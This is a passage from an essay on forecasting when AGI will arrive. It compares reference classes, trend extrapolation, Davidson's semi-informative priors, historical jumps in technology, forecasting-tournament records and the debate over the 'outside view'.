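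At 10^13 operations per joule, such a run would use at least 5.6 terawatt-hours, roughly what a gigawatt reactor produces in eight months. At Forethought's ceiling, it would use about 1,900 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a European household uses in half a year. A forecast for 2030 should therefore focus on power stations and chip factories and can ignore Landauer's limit.

Experiments are a less visible bottleneck. AI can take over the work of researchers, but new ideas still need testing, and tests use chips. Economists describe this with a formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other:

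$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the speed of research, *L* is research labour, and *C* is the computation available for experiments, all set to 1 today. The more negative *ρ* is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. If AI makes labour unlimited while *C* stays at 1, research speeds up by a factor of (½)^(1/*ρ*). This factor is 2 if *ρ* is −1, 4 if it is −0.5, and 32 if it is −0.2.

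Nobody knows how easily labour can replace computation in AI research. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from the staff and computing budgets of four AI companies over about ten years. Labour could replace computation easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for experiments on leading models growing with the models themselves. Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that computation limits progress less than data from ordinary industries suggest, because very capable AI researchers could choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early.

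The evidence from 2026 doesn't show which value of *ρ* is correct. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, which fits all three values. A lasting tenfold speed-up with no extra chips would rule out the first two. Developers are also buying more chips every year, so *C* is not fixed. Research could therefore keep accelerating even if *ρ* is strongly negative, but only as fast as factories and power companies can build.

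### A claimed mathematical limit

Some critics argue for a mathematical limit instead. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning with a realistic amount of resources. They imagine an engineer with perfect data on how people behave in different situations, who has to find a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. They argue that a fast method for this could also quickly determine whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or none beats chance, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. The time needed would therefore grow impractically fast as situations became more complex. But the proof assumes that the learning method must work on any data a computer can generate efficiently, whereas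 human behaviour is a particular kind of data with a great deal of structure. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the same reasoning would make it infeasible to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks have done well since 2012. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why no learning method could exploit its structure. Guerzhoy claims only that the existing proof fails, which leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

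## Forecasts from large sets of past technologies

The physical limits on computing are too distant to help predict when AGI will arrive. Some forecasters have instead collected many past technologies and counted how they turned out. This lets them estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date, but they still have to decide which technologies to count.

### A starting probability for AGI

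In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability, at the end of 2020, this person should have given to AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as a program or set of programs that can do virtually every cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

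Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if all we know about something is that it has failed *T* times in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*T* + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Both figures are far too high for such an ambitious project.

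Davidson kept the form of the rule but lowered the chance of success in the first year from 1/2 to 1/*m*. After *T* failed years, the chance for the next year is then 1/(*m* + *T*). The chance that the next *n* years all fail is

$$\frac{m+T-1}{m+T} \times \frac{m+T}{m+T+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{m+T+n-2}{m+T+n-1}$$

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance of at least one success is

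$$P = 1 - \frac{m+T-1}{m+T+n-1}$$

At the start, when *T* is zero, this reaches 50% after *m* − 1 years, so *m* is roughly the number of years a forecaster in 1956 would have expected the work to take.

Davidson used reference classes to choose *m*. The one he considered most relevant contains ambitious goals that a scientific field is explicitly trying to reach. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, lists examples such as progress from the first ideas about atomic structure to the standard model of particle physics, and from the first attempts at powered flight to the jumbo jet. The examples took 78 years on average, which suggests an *m* between 50 and 100. But they are all successes, so Davidson cut the first-year chance by a factor of three, to 1/300, to allow for forgotten failures. The durations are also rather arbitrary. Solar power, for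 instance, counts as finished in 2017, when it supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity.

Another class contains technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two in all of history and that they become more likely when technology advances faster, which puts the first-year chance below 1 in 130. He had better data for mathematical conjectures, because AI Impacts had found that a notable open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Davidson gave conjectures the least weight because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

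At the end of 2020, *T* was 65 and *n* was 16. The formula then gives:

| First-year chance | Where it comes from | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Ambitious research goals, optimistic reading | 12% |
| 1/100 | Upper end of Davidson's preferred range | 8.9% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | Ambitious research goals, cautious reading | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | Lower end of Davidson's preferred range | 1.5% |

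The forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of class, because the years of failure hardly matter when *m* is large. With a first-year chance of 1/1,000, a forecaster who starts counting in 2000 instead of 1956 still gets a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts that chance much below 5% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

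A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, objected that there was no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for it. In a discussion of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, another reader pointed out that the same numbers should apply to other technologies in the class, such as mind reading or a cure for ageing. Davidson had used this second point to check his first-year probability. If research fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and fewer than one is likely to arrive per decade, the first-year chance for each cannot be very high, and he put the ceiling at about 1/100.

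The larger weakness is that the imaginary person is not allowed to know how close researchers are to AGI. AI has advanced enormously since 2020, but in the formula those six years are only six more failures. At the end of 2026, *T* is 71 and *n* is 10, so a first-year chance of 1/300 gives only 2.6%. Davidson acknowledged this limitation and meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence.

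### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research now involves far more people than a year in the 1960s did. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total AI research as one attempt. If AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, the results would match those from counting years. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so attempts came about 2.5 times as often. This raises *T* in the formula from 65 to about 161 and *n* from 16 to about 40. With *m* still at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 8%.

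He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. This gave 11% if the most expensive run by 2036 cost $100 million and 20% if it cost $100 billion, and he settled on 15%. The lower spending figure was soon out of date, since OpenAI had spent more than $100 million training GPT-4 by 2023, according to Altman.

Davidson's published estimate gives the three ways of counting equal weight and assumes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition. The estimate is useful mainly as a check on people who think history makes AGI by 2036 either nearly impossible or nearly certain.

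### How often trends jump

Forecasters who project a trend also need to know how often trends break. The most thorough count of sudden jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It covers 38 trends, from the height of the tallest building to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than 10 years and classed jumps of 100 years or more as large. It then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to stand out.

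Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, and 12 contained one that was both large and clear. Ten events, each described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), produced all the large, clear jumps. One was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

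Some jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. Aircraft flew slightly faster and further every year, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace notes that intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and that someone following the development of rockets could have predicted it.

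The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a large advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Breaking the sound barrier produced no large jump in the official airspeed record, where the only jump of more than ten years was a 19-year one in 1956. Chess programs showed no jumps between 1984 and 2018.

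AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, which implies about a 1% chance of one per decade.

Applying that 1% directly to AI would be a mistake, because the criterion depends on how fast the trend was already moving. METR's time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 33 doublings, or a factor of nearly ten billion. If horizons grew tenfold overnight, the change could matter a great deal, but AI Impacts would not have recorded it because it equals only one year of progress.

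### How quickly trend forecasts go wrong

Even without a jump, a projected trend becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this decline in reliability using cost data for 53 technologies. For each technology, they forecast costs using only the data available up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They pooled the errors across all the technologies.

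In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, its trend, plus a random shock. The shocks do not cancel out the following year, so next year's forecast has to start from wherever the last shock left the cost. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has estimated the trend from *N* past yearly changes, the typical error *τ* years ahead is

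$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{N}}$$

Under the root, the *τ* term comes from future shocks, and the *τ*²/*N* term comes from error in the estimated trend, which accumulates every year. With five past changes, the forecast error is 1.1*K* after one year, 5.5*K* after ten and 10*K* after twenty. Real shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction. The corrected model matched the pooled errors well.

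The technologies' costs followed very different paths. Coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, after inflation, while solar modules had become more than 2,000 times cheaper since 1956. But each technology's own past was a good guide to its future. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. Using the pooled errors, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. Prices have since fallen by well over half. Experts had done worse with nuclear power, underestimating its costs in the United States by about a factor of three for several decades.

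Costs might also depend more on experience than on time. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested this law in a similar way and found its forecasts only slightly better than those from a simple trend over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction, so a forecaster gains little by using both.

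For AI, these results support projecting a measured trend a few years ahead and widening the forecast range quickly after that. They are a reason to be wary of predicting an early bend in the curve, as the Wharton forecast did. But all 53 series measure costs, which have a natural unit, and a forecaster can't use cost data to determine which time horizon would amount to AGI.

### Ten steps to AGI

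A very different calculation came from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions. The contest's judges thought AGI by 2043 was between 10% and 45% likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

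| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
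| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. The target was demanding because "transformative" AGI had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor, and companies had to be using it on a large scale by 2043.

None of the steps has a final result yet, but events have tested some of the reasoning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the learning step only a 40% chance because people learn many skills through years of feedback, one attempt at a time, and the two saw no quick way for AI to do the same. Developers have since trained models by trial and error on huge numbers of problems at once, wherever a program can check the answer. The 40% estimate now looks too low for mathematics and much of programming, but the question is still open for skills with slow or disputed feedback,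 such as running a business.

Their estimate for running costs looks worse. They assumed that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, though they allowed that AGI might need much less. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was probably enough, which is about what one H100 can do. An H100's purchase price and electricity, spread over five years, come to less than a dollar an hour. At 10^20, the same work would take 100,000 H100s. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents in 2025, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a skilled person would charge, so cost has not been the obstacle on the tasks AI can do.

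Robots remain far from the standard the step requires. No war, pandemic, depression or law had stopped AI development by late 2026, but this is weak evidence, because more than 16 of the 20 years remain. If the five risks of derailment were spread evenly over the period, three and a half years without a derailment would raise the total only from 0.4% to about 0.5%. Treating algorithms, learning and running costs as certain would raise the total to 10%.

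Critics object to multiplying the step probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%, so a forecaster can get a low number just by listing enough steps. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump later won. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump about even odds at each, and arrived at 2%.

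The usual mistake in such calculations is to treat the steps as more independent than they are. If AI already learns faster than people, it can probably also help engineers design robots and chips, which makes those steps more likely. A list of steps also leaves out other routes to the goal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They raised their figures for chips and power to allow for success at the earlier steps, and lowered their figures for avoiding war and regulation because AGI would frighten governments. They also argued that their steps were general enough to cover any route.

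Their defence is reasonable, but people struggle to imagine a world in which nine unlikely things have already happened and then judge how likely the tenth is. Refusing to multiply the probabilities is no safer, because it can lead to the planning fallacy that Kahneman and Tversky described. Davidson tried versions of his model in which researchers had to reach several goals, and these gave similar answers for 2036 because the model treats the number of goals already reached as unknown.

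### The record so far

The best-documented test of AI forecasts began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The results of the first 38 questions are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

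Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
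| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column would suggest that superforecasters had seen a 1-in-32,000 event and experts a 1-in-500 event. That would repeat the mistake of treating related results as independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results together, so the table is closer to showing one large error than four separate ones.

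In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of later results. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was higher than most forecasts, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

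The forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures came from a time when only people worked on them, so it no longer describes how quickly they are solved.

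Todd's scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, and all of them cover the same 18 months of fast progress. Forecasters who underestimated progress in that period might look better over ten years. Forecasts of effects on jobs and economic growth did better, since most people expected little change by now and Todd found little.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Early AI researchers often made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

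Some recent forecasts also expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions. By August, five had been resolved, and only the one about the olympiad had come true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These predictions are a poor sample of forecasts in general, because bold predictions attract attention partly for being unlikely. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months.

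*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At that pace, three years of the scenario would take four. However, the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, less than the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning then.

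### Did forecasters choose the wrong class?

The superforecasters who made slow forecasts for AI in the tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. People who assumed that most technologies take longer than their supporters promise would not have made these mistakes. This gives some reason to doubt that the AI forecasts were slow because the superforecasters compared AI with technologies in general.

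Experts expected faster progress in AI and climate technology than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they expected hydrogen to cost $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Knowing a field well may make people more optimistic about it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field progresses quickly.

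AI researchers' survey forecasts also do not seem to be based on a historical reference class. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The record of past technologies barely changed between those surveys, but ChatGPT came out, so respondents were probably reacting to current AI systems.

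Todd explains his own errors unusually clearly. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a version of the reference class problem in which the competing classes are two periods of the same history. He also misjudged the shape of the curve, which no choice of class would have corrected. A low score that doubles at regular intervals rises from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, while someone who expects another two points each time predicts 10% after the same four intervals. He also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results, which is a judgement about how mathematics works.

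The written reasons given by sceptics of AI risk better fit the idea of a wrong reference class. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI, for eight weeks of discussion. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. But they were discussing catastrophe, not test scores, so their reasons may not explain the 2.3%.

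A bad choice of reference class may not be the whole problem, because other participants might have been able to point it out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 participants had incentives to share their best arguments and spent four months doing so, yet neither side moved the other much on the long-term risks. Accuracy on the short-term questions did not resolve the disagreement either, because it had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the long-term risks.

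On the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts was not clearly better. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, had already drawn a similar lesson from earlier research, in which numerical forecasts generally beat verbal ones and explicit models of AI progress beat intuition. The tournament favored extending trends because many of its questions concerned things that change slowly, but the same method would have failed for the airspeed record after 1965.

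## What the cases share and how to choose among them

Extending a trend suits some questions and not others, so forecasters need some way to judge, before they know the outcome, which past cases a new one resembles. The main comparisons differ in what stood in the way, whether anything had already done the job, how far off any physical limit was, and who was willing to pay:

| Case | Limit from tested theory? | Existence proof | Headroom | Who paid | Outcome |
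|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1900 | No | Birds, gliders, models | No relevant limit | The Wrights | Flew in 1903 |
| Fission, 1933 | No | None known | No relevant limit | Universities, then governments | Reactor in 1942 |
| Supersonic aircraft, 1940 | Only the speed of light | Bullets and shells | About 1.4 million | US Army and NACA | Flew in 1947 |
| Fusion power, 1955 | No | The Sun, hydrogen bombs | No relevant limit | Governments, later investors | No power station yet |
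| Moon landing, 1961 | No | Partial: a crewed orbit, a Moon probe | No relevant limit | US government | Landed in 1969 |
| Faster-than-light travel, 1961 | Yes | None | None: the goal is past the limit | Nobody | Not achieved |
| Cancer cure, 1971 | No | Cures for a few cancers | Unknown | US government | More cures, fewer deaths |
| Faster aircraft, 1976 | Only the speed of light | The X-15 | About 300,000 | Almost nobody | Record still stands |
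| More efficient chips, 2025 | Yes, for erasing bits | Perhaps the brain | Up to 3 million | Chip buyers | Still improving |

Tested theory ruled out only one of these goals, faster-than-light travel. The others had very different outcomes. Engineers reached four of them within ten years of the date in the table, but after seventy years nobody has built a fusion power station. Headroom below the physical limit doesn't explain the difference. Light was about 1.4 million times faster than the fastest aircraft in 1940 and still about 300,000 times faster in 1976, but aircraft have not become much faster since 1976, as they did after 1940.

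Money explains more, because in each of the four quick successes somebody kept paying until the technology worked. The Wrights used money from their bicycle shop. The engineers could also test the uncertain parts fairly quickly, in a wind tunnel or by counting neutrons, while fusion researchers often had to build a larger machine to learn more. Cancer researchers had plenty of money but no common technical core to improve, and having such a core is one of the conditions in the Sarewitz–Nelson rules.

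Fission fits this pattern badly. In 1933 it had no known existence proof, and Szilard could not raise £2,000, yet the first reactor ran nine years later. Fusion had a very strong existence proof, but engineers have still not built a fusion power plant. Chips also fit badly, because Landauer's limit is real but engineers will probably reach the limits of the present design long before it. Since these are all famous cases, the share that succeeded can't be used as a base rate.

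### Seven checks

The differences between the cases suggest seven checks for anyone who wants to compare AI with a past technology.

Whether a goal is possible, when it will be reached and how far progress can go are best treated as separate questions. The Sun is excellent evidence that fusion is possible, but it is almost no help in predicting when a fusion power station will open. Even certainty that something is possible may barely change the estimated chance that it will happen by a given date. Davidson gave an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Assuming instead that AGI is possible would raise that estimate only to about 9%.

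One way to find out what an alleged bound rests on is to name the assumption that would have to be false for the bound to fail. The speed of light limit rests on special relativity, the infinity at Mach 1 rested on Prandtl and Glauert's simplification, and the floor that DeepMind's researchers found in text prediction rests on the shape of a fitted curve. Sometimes the only assumption is that nobody will discover anything relevant, as in Rutherford's case.

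It helps to look for an existence proof and list which parts of the goal it covers. For supersonic flight, a bullet shows that an object can reach the speed, but not that an aircraft can be controlled at that speed. The lack of a known existence proof is weaker evidence against feasibility than it seems, because people may not have noticed one. The natural reactors at Oklo ran two billion years before Rutherford gave his speech, but nobody had discovered them yet.

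Headroom has a clear meaning only if we can state present performance and the limit in the same unit, which nobody can do for "intelligence". Where the units match, the ratio between the two shows whether progress could reach the limit before the forecast date. A large ratio removes one objection to a forecast of rapid progress but gives no reason to expect it.

Check that the inputs can keep growing. Suppose each doubling of performance multiplies the cost by *g*, and buyers will pay at most *G* times the present cost. The number of doublings left is then

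$$n = \frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion, nobody will pay more than $100 billion for one, and each doubling of the time horizon doubles the cost (*g* = 2). Then *n* is 6.6, which gives about two years of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. If better algorithms reduce *g* to 1.5, *n* rises to 11.4 and progress lasts almost three and a half years. These costs are invented, and nobody knows the true value of *g* for time horizons, but a forecaster who expects the trend to continue implicitly assumes one.

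Forecasters should choose the members of a reference class before looking at outcomes, and should include failures. The US government has backed an atomic bomb, a moon landing, a nuclear-powered bomber, a supersonic airliner, a cure for cancer, energy independence by 1980 and a fusion demonstration plant by about 2000. It fully achieved only the bomb and the landing. Laplace's rule, in its general form, puts the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* attempts at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Someone who remembers only the two successes gets 75%, while someone who counts all seven programmes gets 33%. Even these seven were picked because they are well known. A fair class would include every programme that met a stated rule, such as all federal programmes above a certain cost with a stated technical goal.

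It is better to use several reference classes and report the spread of their estimates. The classes Davidson used to set first-year chances gave probabilities of AGI by 2036 ranging from 1.5% to 12%. A forecaster who publishes only a figure from the middle of that range hides that the choice of class can change the answer eightfold.

### Research on choosing a class

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics breaks down when two narrow classes overlap. The philosopher Renée Bolinger gives an example in which only ten of the thousand people at a rodeo paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class, and the narrowest class contains only Alfred. But Alfred must have paid, because otherwise the nine Scouts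 and two Canadians who did would be eleven different people, and only ten people paid. This can't be worked out from any of the three percentages alone, so it can help to check how classes overlap before choosing one.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that philosophers can't escape the reference class problem by treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. A theory of how strongly people should believe that John Smith will live another eleven years has to specify which facts about Smith matter, which amounts to choosing a reference class. A theory that permits any consistent set of beliefs avoids this choice but gives no guidance. Hájek concluded that a probability is always relative to some condition, so no choice of class is neutral. On this view, "the chance of AGI by 2036" is incomplete unless the condition is stated. Davidson's 1.5% and 12% depend on different conditions,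 and anyone who quotes one of these figures should include its condition.

In a 1972 textbook, Joseph Martino, who forecast technology for the US Air Force, gave a checklist for comparing two technologies by their similarities in technology, economics, management, politics, society, culture, intellectual climate, religion and ethics, and the natural environment. Someone who compared Concorde with earlier airliners on technology alone would have expected it to replace them, as jets had replaced propeller planes. Its fuel bills, its noise and the ban on flights over land come under other headings. The checklist makes omissions easy to spot, but it has no rule for weighing a good match on one point against a bad match on another.

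The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether a stricter procedure makes forecasting by analogy more accurate. As Green describes it in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the new case, and match its outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, so the experts cannot adjust the analogies to fit a conclusion they already hold.

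Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Unaided forecasts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right, rising to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

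The 60% is less impressive than it looks, because experts were not randomly assigned to that group, and people who can recall two good analogies may simply know more. More than half of all forecasts made with the procedure were also wrong. The condition is hard to meet for AGI, since few forecasters have worked on a fusion reactor or a moon landing. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that, in a companion study, experts were right in 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41% of their 35 low-confidence forecasts. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance, but higher confidence clearly did not indicate greater accuracy.

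Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews the results. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly in world politics and less than a year away. The organisers scored them by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

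$$B = 2(q - o)^2$$

where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5, and the best individual in the second year averaged 0.14.

The project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in probability. It covered comparison classes (the project's name for reference classes), averaging, statistical models and common biases. The training improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Trained forecasters tagged 69% of their written explanations with the principles they had used, and comparison classes were the only principle with a significant link to accuracy.

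The random assignment shows that the training as a whole worked. The finding about comparison classes is weaker, because forecasters chose which principles to use and reported their own choices. Perhaps they used comparison classes on questions that had good ones. Kokotajlo also notes that political events become much harder to predict beyond about two years, so the results provide little direct evidence about advanced AI. He still concluded that researchers should use the outside view far more than came naturally to them.

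### The argument over the "outside view"

Two years later Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they were using instead. He had heard the term applied to reference class forecasting, but also to extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things they call the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Tetlock's results support reference classes on a certain kind of question, and Kokotajlo thought people were treating those results as support for methods nobody had tested.

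Yudkowsky made a related complaint in 2012, in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might be a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky called this sort of argument "reference class tennis", in which each player has a favourite class and treats it as the end of the discussion. The economist Robin Hanson's favourite was the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's was technologies that improve as steadily as computer chips. Yudkowsky traced the habit back to Socrates, who argued in Plato's *Phaedo* that since waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, the living must come from the dead.

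When Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term, Yudkowsky predicted that people would go on doing the same thing and call it reference class forecasting. He suggested a stricter test, under which a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. His example of a proper class was a person's record of delivering Christmas presents late, which predicts how late this year's will be. Another participant replied that even this requires judgement, because the forecaster has to decide whether to count the last ten years or a whole lifetime.

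Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, defended the term "outside view". In his experience, people usually made clear what they meant by it. He also thought most of the methods on Kokotajlo's list were alike in relying on statistics about similar cases rather than on a causal model of the case at hand. He thought most intellectuals used such methods too little, because a clever causal argument is more satisfying and makes its author look knowledgeable. He was happy to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are many.

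Garfinkel's example was a once-popular argument that human-level AI should arrive when computers match the processing power of human brains, because AI had recently reached the intelligence of insects just as computers matched the processing power of insect brains. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had already seen insect-level machines around 1990, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated them to the 1970s. Someone who knew how often experts had formed this impression would have trusted it less. Garfinkel accepted that a careful comparison of what insects and AI systems can do would make the earlier claims less relevant.

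Garfinkel also answered the tennis objection by pointing out that Tetlock's forecasters did well even though they could have chosen many different classes for every political question. This is a good point about political questions, where a forecaster who picks bad classes finds out within a year. People who forecast AGI get no such correction, so Yudkowsky's test is safer for them. Flyvbjerg's 172 roads pass that test easily. Nearly every comparison between AI and a past technology fails it and is an analogy, because a language model differs from an aircraft and a reactor more than those two differ from each other.

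### AI as normal technology

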